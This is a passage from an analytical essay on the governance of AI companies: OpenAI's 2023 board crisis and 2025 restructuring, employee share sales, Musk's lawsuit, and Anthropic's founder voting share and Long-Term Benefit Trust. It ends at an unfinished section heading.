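The offer also weakened the board's argument for standing firm. After the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. In principle, a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe might do better to close than to build something dangerous. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building AI there, under directors with ordinary duties to shareholders, and the nonprofit would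 have lost most of its influence over the technology.

Sutskever and Brockman had expected OpenAI to become more important than the people in it. A company may be more important than any one person, even its chief executive, but in 2023 most of OpenAI's value still depended on several hundred people who could work elsewhere. A board in that position needs substitutes for the people and resources it might lose. The closest substitutes OpenAI's directors found were Anthropic's managers, but talks with them failed within days.

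### Why did almost everyone sign?

One explanation is that employees had money at stake. When the board fired Altman, they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) cited a report that the sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital as buyer, was expected to close as soon as the following month. The firing put the sale in doubt. According to a report by The Information, quoted by The Loadstar, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to be cancelled or the price to fall.

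The share sale was set to continue once Altman returned. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put its size at up to $1 billion, possibly more. That is about $1.3 million for each of 770 employees, although former staff and other investors could sell too. Employees would probably have lost the sale if they had left for Microsoft, but could save it if their threat to leave succeeded. Those who cared only about their shares therefore had good reason to sign and to hope that the board gave in.

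Another explanation is that the staff trusted Altman. Many probably did, and the letter demanded his return. But Murati signed it after supplying much of the evidence against him, and Sutskever signed it after writing the memo. According to Calcalist, Sutskever later testified, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." He denied worrying about his shares, which were worth about $7 billion by May 2026. His answer may be sincere, but it is hard to test, because he would have lost both his life's work and his fortune if OpenAI had collapsed. Most of the others who signed faced the same losses on a smaller scale.

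The board also explained itself badly. The directors had a 52-page memo but gave the staff one vague sentence. The employees' letter complained about how the directors had handled the dismissal and called them incompetent to oversee the company. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and he later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Secrecy protected the vote, but it also meant that the directors could not prepare the staff, the managers or Microsoft for the news, and they had almost no allies afterward.

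A fuller explanation might have won the board some time, and perhaps some of the staff, but I doubt it would have been enough by itself. The board's best evidence came from Murati, who would have had to stand behind it in public. Employees would still have been weighing complaints about Altman's honesty against the possible loss of their company, and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive. Some people who distrusted Altman signed, so trust in him cannot be the only reason. Employees' wish to save the company and their shares in it could explain nearly every signature, but nobody has published data on whether those with more shares signed sooner.

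### What have employees sold since?

OpenAI's staff have sold far more stock since the crisis than they stood to sell before it. Goldman (2024) reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, offered to buy shares from roughly 400 current and former employees at $210 each. That sale came to $1.5 billion, or about $3.75 million per seller if all 400 took part. SoftBank later bought another $1 billion of employee shares (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025, employees sold $6.6 billion of stock (Sharecast News, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its own money on employee shares, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

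| Sale | Amount | Value of OpenAI | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending in November 2023 | Up to $1 billion or more | $86 billion | Investors led by Thrive |
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| Reported in August 2025 | $1 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Thrive, SoftBank and others |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

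The four later sales totaled about $16 billion. By November 2026, investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That is more than 14 times the 2023 figure, although each share has gained less because OpenAI has issued new ones.

The sales help OpenAI keep its staff. Meta was offering some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, and Fortune (2025) suggested that the October sale could help OpenAI persuade people to turn such offers down. Only people who had worked at OpenAI for at least two years could take part, which gave newer staff a reason to stay.

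Selling shares could also make employees more independent. Someone who has already made several million dollars from selling shares can afford to resign on principle, and has less to lose if the share price falls. But when OpenAI authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, employees sold only about two-thirds of that amount. Some may have been waiting for a higher price.

A future board that wanted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive would therefore face staff with more to lose than in 2023. Staff could still use their bargaining power against a chief executive who abandoned the mission, but they would have to be willing to damage the value of their own shares. In 2023, the course most of them favoured also protected that value.

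## Did OpenAI's restructuring move control from the charity to insiders?

About a year after OpenAI's staff forced the board to take Altman back, the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control altogether. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors, but it gave up much of its authority over the rest of the business. Staff and investors gained ordinary shares with no limit on what they can earn. Critics doubt that the Foundation's directors are independent enough of the company to use the power they kept.

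### What did the charity control before 2025?

From 2019 the nonprofit managed OpenAI's business through a subsidiary. Employees and investors had rights to a share of the profits, up to a cap. Any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If an investor had put in $10 million and its share of the profits had come to $3 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion.

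OpenAI had also said that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's inventions did not cover AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit could therefore have kept AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity. Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the restructuring, and one of its leaders, Page Hedley, worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.

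The profit caps may have restrained investors less than they seemed to. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that large technology companies often invest in AI start-ups to get early access to technology, which a cap does not affect. Capped investors also have less reason to give up value today, including by paying for safety, for a larger gain later. The caps still determined who would get the money if OpenAI became enormously profitable.

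### The plan to end the charity's control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. It would own a minority of the shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company depending on the valuation used. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because their authority over it came from the nonprofit's control.

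In April 2025 Hedley and others sent the two attorneys general a public letter, also called *Not for Private Gain*, asking them to stop the plan. The signatories included AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates, according to Weiss. A headline listed by the charity-rating site Charity Navigator shows that former employees joined the appeal. They were defending the nonprofit's power over OpenAI's chief executive, whom almost all of the company's staff had supported against the nonprofit's board in 2023.

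OpenAI backed down on 5 May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, prompted this decision. That is the department's account of its own work, but the department had been reviewing the plan since October 2024, and OpenAI needed it not to object.

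OpenAI's managers may also have wanted to keep the nonprofit in charge because its control could protect them from investors, provided its board was on their side. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend off a takeover bid by Musk, and noted that companies commonly use such powers to protect founders. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the nonprofit's directors were loyal to the company, their right to choose the company's board would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

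The nonprofit lost its profit caps in the same announcement. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) responded to a petition from other critics in a letter to Bonta, saying that many of their legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

### What the attorneys general accepted in October 2025

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the new company and Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, worth about $235 billion at the time. OpenAI gives no separate figure for employees, so the size of the insiders' stake is unclear.

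The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors while the Foundation holds these shares, and only that board can decide to give them up. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the company's board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry votes for directors.

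Other shareholders' one power over the board is to remove a director by a two-thirds vote, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation would choose the replacement. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares must support it. Issuing new shares can make removal easier by diluting the Foundation's stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, which took its value to $852 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026). If the Foundation bought none of those shares, its stake fell to about 22% and the support needed fell to about 86% of the other shares. Removal would still be difficult, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that shareholders could use this power against directors who care too much about the mission.

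The Foundation's strongest power over the company's work concerns safety. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an AI model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. On everything else they balance the two, as directors of other public benefit corporations do. It therefore matters which decisions count as safety and security decisions, and this isn't very clear. Lobbying against AI regulation, for example, might affect safety a great deal without counting as a safety decision. The memorandum defines the committee's authority partly by reference to a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal.

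The attorneys general also attached conditions that let them watch what happens:

- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a cut in its own Class N rights. California can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense.
- Senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
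- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of management.

These conditions have some gaps. An attorney general has a right to notice of a change but no veto, and would probably have to go to court to stop it. The company's own board decides which of its directors are independent. OpenAI must also adopt its 2018 charter as a guide to its mission. In the charter, it promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. But this promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company.

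The campaign's comparison of the three arrangements, in shortened form, runs as follows.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
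| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

Not For Private Gain considers the outcome much better than the original plan and worse than what the nonprofit had before.

### Was it a good deal for the charity?

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argues that the nonprofit kept control and gained the means to do far more good. His *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) sets out an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

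But the $14 million is a poor baseline, because it leaves out the nonprofit's claim on future profits. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how much money OpenAI makes. If its profits are merely very large, the nonprofit should do better with 26% of the company than with about 2%. If AGI makes profits far above the old caps, the nonprofit might have received most of them under the old arrangement, but will now receive only roughly its share. Outsiders can't calculate how high profits would have to be for the old arrangement to be better for the nonprofit, because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps in detail.

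The Foundation has some protection if profits turn out to be huge. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a similar incentive, because its ability to fund cures now depends on the success of the company whose products it is supposed to be willing to stop.

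Delaware hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. California agreed not to object on the condition that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. The deal therefore received outside scrutiny, although the public cannot check the analysis.

The Foundation has given away little of this wealth so far, partly because it received the shares only in late October 2025 and cannot easily sell them. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end holdings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In March 2026 it promised to spend at least $1 billion over the following year and put Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, in charge of its AI safety work, according to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion*. Zaremba knows the technology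 well, but someone with his history may find it hard to fund research that would embarrass OpenAI.

### Who controls the Foundation?

In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. The eighth, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

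Altman was the only executive among the eight, so insiders were far from a majority. The argument that they control the Foundation rests on how the other directors were chosen and whom they depend on. The law professor Jesse Fried says that Altman selected the current board himself (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). This goes too far in at least one case, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and stayed on the board. But all the other independent directors joined when Altman returned or later, and those who joined later know that the other directors who voted to dismiss him left the board.

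OpenAI says that the shared membership avoids "fragmented governance". One advantage is that people who sit on the company's board should learn much more about what it is doing. The directors who dismissed Altman complained that managers did not keep them informed. However, the shared directors have two jobs that can conflict. For example, the company must give the Foundation access to its research and staff. If the two sides disagree about how much access is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But nearly all of its members also sit on the company's board, so they would first have to disagree with a decision made by their other board.

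To address this conflict, California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. It seems unlikely to make much difference to a director who has already spent months helping the company prepare a product.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further than most critics. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The board's dismissal of Altman looks like an attempt to do so, but its failure somewhat supports Weissman's point. Still, his test is demanding, because a safety committee that persuades managers to delay a model may never need to use its veto, and outsiders might not hear about it.

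In July 2026 David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, according to the foundation. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and safety committee. He has only an observer's seat at the company. The attorneys general had required a second director who sits on the foundation's board but not the company's within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano was appointed several weeks before that deadline.

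Christiano led research on aligning AI with human interests at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He said that joining the board was not an endorsement and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. His appointment suggests that the board did not want only friendly directors.

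Christiano and Kolter can still do little on the full board without help. If none of the earlier directors has left, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also serve the company. To replace the company's directors, the two would need four of those nine to join them in a majority of six. They have more influence on the safety committee, which can stop a release on its own. The Foundation's board could try to narrow the committee's authority, but it would have to notify California first, and OpenAI has agreed in writing that the power to halt releases will continue.

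Fully independent directors might also give way under pressure, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. Weiss argues that even directors whose interests match society's can give way if the alternative is that the start-up fails. The restructuring gave the Foundation clearer legal rights, but researchers can still leave and investors can still withhold their money.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

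OpenAI replied that Musk's donations came with no promise that it would remain purely a nonprofit, and that he had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. The emails from 2017 support the second point. OpenAI also called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, since Musk had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

Some insiders, including Sutskever, became very rich, but their wealth alone does not show that the charity lost out. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company, which they said had created about $200 billion of value for the nonprofit. It is harder to judge how that compares with what the nonprofit would have had if insiders and investors had taken less.

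The court never ruled on that question. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2023, but the jury found that he knew about the conduct as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said that substantial evidence supported it.

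The verdict was that Musk waited too long to sue, so it did not resolve whether OpenAI's leaders wronged the charity. Musk called the result a technicality and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI has already filed an appeal there, but in a different case, about trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

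### The inquiry and the postponed listing

The California attorney general's office has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, according to Aguilar and Bracy. Both are members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, which received the confirmation in response to a public records request. They do not say what the investigation covers, and an open investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing.

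OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. The coalition then wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, urging it to make OpenAI disclose the risks of its unusual structure. In their article the following month, Aguilar and Bracy said the regulator should pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI had disclosed those risks. They warned investors that a charity legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price would choose the company's directors. This warning is nearly the reverse of Weissman's complaint that the Foundation's control is an illusion, since investors would have little to fear from illusory control.

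OpenAI then put the listing off. In September Altman said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety, and that OpenAI would not list in 2026 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). A company that feared pressure from public shareholders during a dangerous period might well wait. But while it waits, OpenAI also doesn't have to publish a prospectus, which would probably show how much of the company its leaders own and how the Foundation's powers work in detail.

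OpenAI still needs large amounts of private money. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* reports that the company lost $39 billion in 2025. Most of that was an accounting charge on the investors' old profit rights, which the restructuring replaced with shares. Asianet Newsable puts the loss without such items at $8 billion. Private investors can set terms each time OpenAI asks for more money, and they may eventually want the Foundation's powers reduced. Fried expects that if the structure makes a listing difficult, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. OpenAI cannot end its memorandum with California without the attorney general's written consent.

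## How did Anthropic's founders gain a majority of the votes?

Anthropic's founders gained a majority of the shareholders' votes as the company went ahead with its listing, while OpenAI put off its own. Anthropic amended its charter to create a new share with 50.1% of the general votes, and issued it to Founder LLC, a company that seven founders own. This recapitalisation took less than six months.

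### From the first draft to the listing

Before 2026 the founders had no extra votes. Anthropic relied on the Long-Term Benefit Trust for protection against its investors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created a class of stock for the Trust, Class T, when it closed a funding round in 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic as outside lawyers, describe the Trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board.

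In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) worked out who had chosen the seven directors in office just before the listing. Common shareholders elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The Trust elected the other four.

Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares all seven of Anthropic's drafts. The first contained no founder share, and a later amendment added it. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported on 18 August that Anthropic was preparing the change to help insulate its founders from outside shareholders. By September the company was asking shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's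 *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October.

The proposal probably needed the vote of at least one director chosen by the Trust. One of the Trust's four seats had been empty since May, so it had chosen three of the six sitting directors. If all six voted, the other three could produce only a tie. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties, but not where he had a conflict of interest, and he stood to gain from the founder share.

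Shareholders also had reasons to agree. The Trust already chose most of the board, so their votes decided less than they would at an ordinary company, and anyone who disliked the change could soon sell on the open market. New investors knew the terms before they bought shares. A Legal 500 article advises founders to settle control before they sell the first public share and to accept any effect on the share price.

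If buyers did demand a discount, Anthropic was still able to price its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had set eight days earlier. Trading began the next day. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record, and placed another $26 billion privately with six technology companies. Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares, or 1.4% of their holding, worth $280 million at the offering price.

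### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them, based on the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, staff, investors and the public | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general votes together | Yes |
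| F (the founder share) | Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few special matters | No |

General votes cover nearly everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the Trust does not choose. The founders' 50.1% is fixed, so issuing new Class A shares does not reduce it. The company told buyers of Class A stock that they generally could not affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

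Amazon and Google each own Anthropic stock worth more than $100 billion at the listing price, but their Class N stock carries no general vote. If they sell it to an unrelated buyer, it converts to Class A stock and gains votes. Those votes come out of the 49.9% that all Class A holders share, so the founders' share of the votes doesn't shrink.

### How Founder LLC decides

The seven members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the founder share, regardless of how many shares they hold, and a majority decides. Any four of them can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

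If the members cannot form a majority, Founder LLC casts the founder share's votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the remaining six split evenly over a merger, and Class A holders favour it by 70 to 30. Founder LLC must cast 70% of its votes for the merger, so the other shareholders in effect decide the outcome. With seven members and a yes-or-no question, a tie is possible only if somebody abstains.

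The arrangement spreads power more widely than one in which a single founder has most of the votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which carries a Reuters report, contrasts it with SpaceX and notes that the seven founders have stayed together for five years. But the seven are not independent of one another, because Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister and run the company where the other five work. The Amodeis need only two of those five to direct the founder share.

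Ben Mann has no vote in Founder LLC, although he has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021 and the company still calls him a co-founder. The only explanation Dina (2026) found, in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, was a footnote stating that Mann is not a member. An Anthropic spokesperson said that his role had not changed. With Mann as an eighth member, votes could have tied four to four.

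A member can lose their place by resigning from Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause". How easily the others could push out a dissenter depends on who decides what counts as cause. Members can also name successors in a confidential, ranked list, so a shareholder who trusts the seven founders cannot check who might replace them.

The founder share has no fixed end date, but it lapses once Founder LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. According to Lichtenberg, only the original seven founders count toward the three, but the Reuters report, which drew on an earlier draft, refers to "co-founders or their successors". If successors count, the share could outlast all the founders; otherwise it must end within their working lives or soon after. In either case, if Founder LLC had three members and still decided by majority, two people could direct 50.1%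 of the votes.

Losing the founder share would not give public shareholders control of the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace it. The Trust would also keep its Class T share, which has no expiry date.

### The arithmetic of control

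Press reports give different figures for each founder's stake because they divide roughly the same number of shares by different totals. Financial Express lists about 240 million Class A shares for each founder, which was 3.6% or 3.7% of all Class A stock before the listing and 3.2% afterwards. Class A stock carries 49.9% of the general votes, so each founder's 3.2% of that stock carries about 1.6% of the general votes.

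The share counts also vary slightly. Dario Amodei has 240.6 million shares before the listing in one table and 245.3 million in another. The larger figure includes 4.6 million shares that charitable funds own but he has the right to vote. Each founder's count also includes about 2.8 million options and stock units, which carry no votes until they turn into shares.

| Measure, after the listing | One founder | Seven founders |
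|---|---|---|
| Share of Class A stock | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| Share of general votes from their own stock | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Share of general votes including the founder share | | 61.3% |
| Share of all stock outstanding | About 1.8% | About 12.6% |
| Share of all stock, counting shares promised but not yet issued | About 1.3% | About 9.3% |

The last two rows show the founders' holdings as a share of Anthropic's value at the listing price, which is about $1.1 trillion based on shares outstanding and $1.5 trillion based on the wider count.

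Without the founder share, the seven would have had about 22% of the votes, and the other shareholders could have outvoted them. To reach 50.1%, they would have had to buy roughly 2.1 billion more Class A shares, which would have cost more than $170 billion at the listing price. The founder share gave them the same voting power without the purchase, so the shareholders who would have sold kept their stock.

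If four of the seven founders agree, they can outvote everyone else, including the other three. Their own stock gives them 6.4% of the general votes, and the founder share raises that to 56.5%, although they own about 7% of the company.

The founders would keep their majority even if they gave away most of their shares. They have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. If they give away all of that 80% and keep no votes over it, their stake would fall to about 2.5% of the stock outstanding, but their share of the general votes would fall from 61.3% to 52.3%. A founder can give away up to 98% of their stock and still vote in Founder LLC. If all seven did so, they would own about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic and still have a majority. Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection to founders with small stakes applies especially strongly here. But such founders would also gain almost nothing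 personally from a rise in the share price, which is an advantage if the worry is that they will put profit ahead of safety.

### What the founders still cannot do

Founder LLC can decide who fills only three of the board's seven seats. The Trust fills the other four, and neither the founders nor the public can vote against its choices. The September draft of the prospectus assigned two of the founders' three seats to the Amodeis and the third to a director still to be named. Before the listing, preferred shareholders had chosen one director, so the founders gained their influence over that seat at the expense of outside investors, while the Trust kept its four seats.

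NDTV Profit notes that the Trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It would have to work through its four directors, who could outvote the other three. If they refused, the Trust could replace them with people who were willing.

Mergers and charter changes need approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the Trust's directors and the founders can each block them. The founders' votes decide proposals from ordinary shareholders.

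In November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the crisis at OpenAI could happen there too. He told all of them that it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But four directors could lawfully dismiss Dario Amodei, and Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's staff did with Sam Altman. Amodei would also be in a stronger position than Altman, who had no votes after his dismissal. Amodei would apparently keep his place in Founder LLC unless he was dismissed for cause, and with three other founders he could put himself back on the board.

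A single vacancy is also enough to remove the Trust's majority on the board. Jay Kreps, whom the Trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors the Trust had chosen and three it had not, and the chief executive could break most ties. The Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat, and loops urged it to.

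Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because, according to its prospectus, the Trust elects most of the board. The Trust already had that power before Anthropic issued the founder share. Legal 500 instead links the status to the founder share, which Anthropic issued immediately before the offering so that the exemptions for controlled companies would apply from the moment of listing. Anthropic uses the exemption only for its nominating and corporate governance committee, where Daniela Amodei has a seat. Its audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express.

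### Who are the trustees?

The Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant in late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so shareholders do not choose them.

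Anthropic's description of the Trust lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees is best known for it. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. People with the trustees' backgrounds may be very good at noticing that a chief executive is misleading his board, but they would find it harder to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release. For that, they would have to rely on the directors they elect or the managers those directors oversee.

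The Trust can learn about some of Anthropic's plans in advance. Under the charter that Anthropic amended in September, the company must notify the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The Trust could then try to stop the transfer through its directors.

### Who can remove the Trust?

Critics questioned the Trust's power before anyone proposed a founder share. In 2024 AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. A scholarly paper described in Fortune also argues that a supermajority of investors can end the Trust, though it favors Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's.

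The charter contains no power to remove the Trust against its will. loops examined the version in force in October and found that Class T stock could be abolished only with the Trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. Any such power must therefore come from the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. A separate voting agreement, which might limit the Trust's choice of directors, was not public either. loops called on Anthropic to publish both, because the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity and the public has an interest in knowing who controls it.

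How hard it is to remove the Trust depends on the size of the supermajority required and on whether the founder share counts towards it. Suppose removal takes 85% of the votes, and only Class A stock and perhaps the founder share can vote.

| | Founders' votes | Everyone else's votes | Can the others reach 85% alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder share counts | 61.3% | 38.7% | No |
| The founder share does not count | 22.4% | 77.6% | No |
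| The founder share does not count, and the founders have given away 80% of their stock | 4.5% | 95.5% | Yes |

If the founder share counts, outside investors cannot remove the Trust without the founders under any threshold above 38.7%. The founders could not remove the Trust alone either, because they would need another 23.7 percentage points, or about 61% of everyone else's votes.

If it does not count, the founders can still block removal at first, because their own stock exceeds 15% of the total. They would lose that power if they gave away enough shares without keeping the right to vote them. Dario Amodei has kept that right for the shares in his charitable funds. A founder who fulfilled the pledge without keeping that right could leave the Trust more exposed to investors.

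Employees other than the founders hold Class E stock, which carries votes only on special matters and expires when the founder share does. According to thezvi, employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity. He concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

If he is right, the danger to the Trust now comes from managers rather than investors. In 2024, people feared that investors would abolish the Trust because it got in the way of profit. The founder share makes that much harder, which helps the Trust protect the company's mission. But the Trust must now oversee managers who can override it with their staff's support. The founders would still have to persuade those employees, and the ones with the most votes would be those who had promised the most to charity.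 They may care more than most about Anthropic's purpose, but they may also trust its founders more than they trust four outside trustees. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

### Did the founders need the votes?

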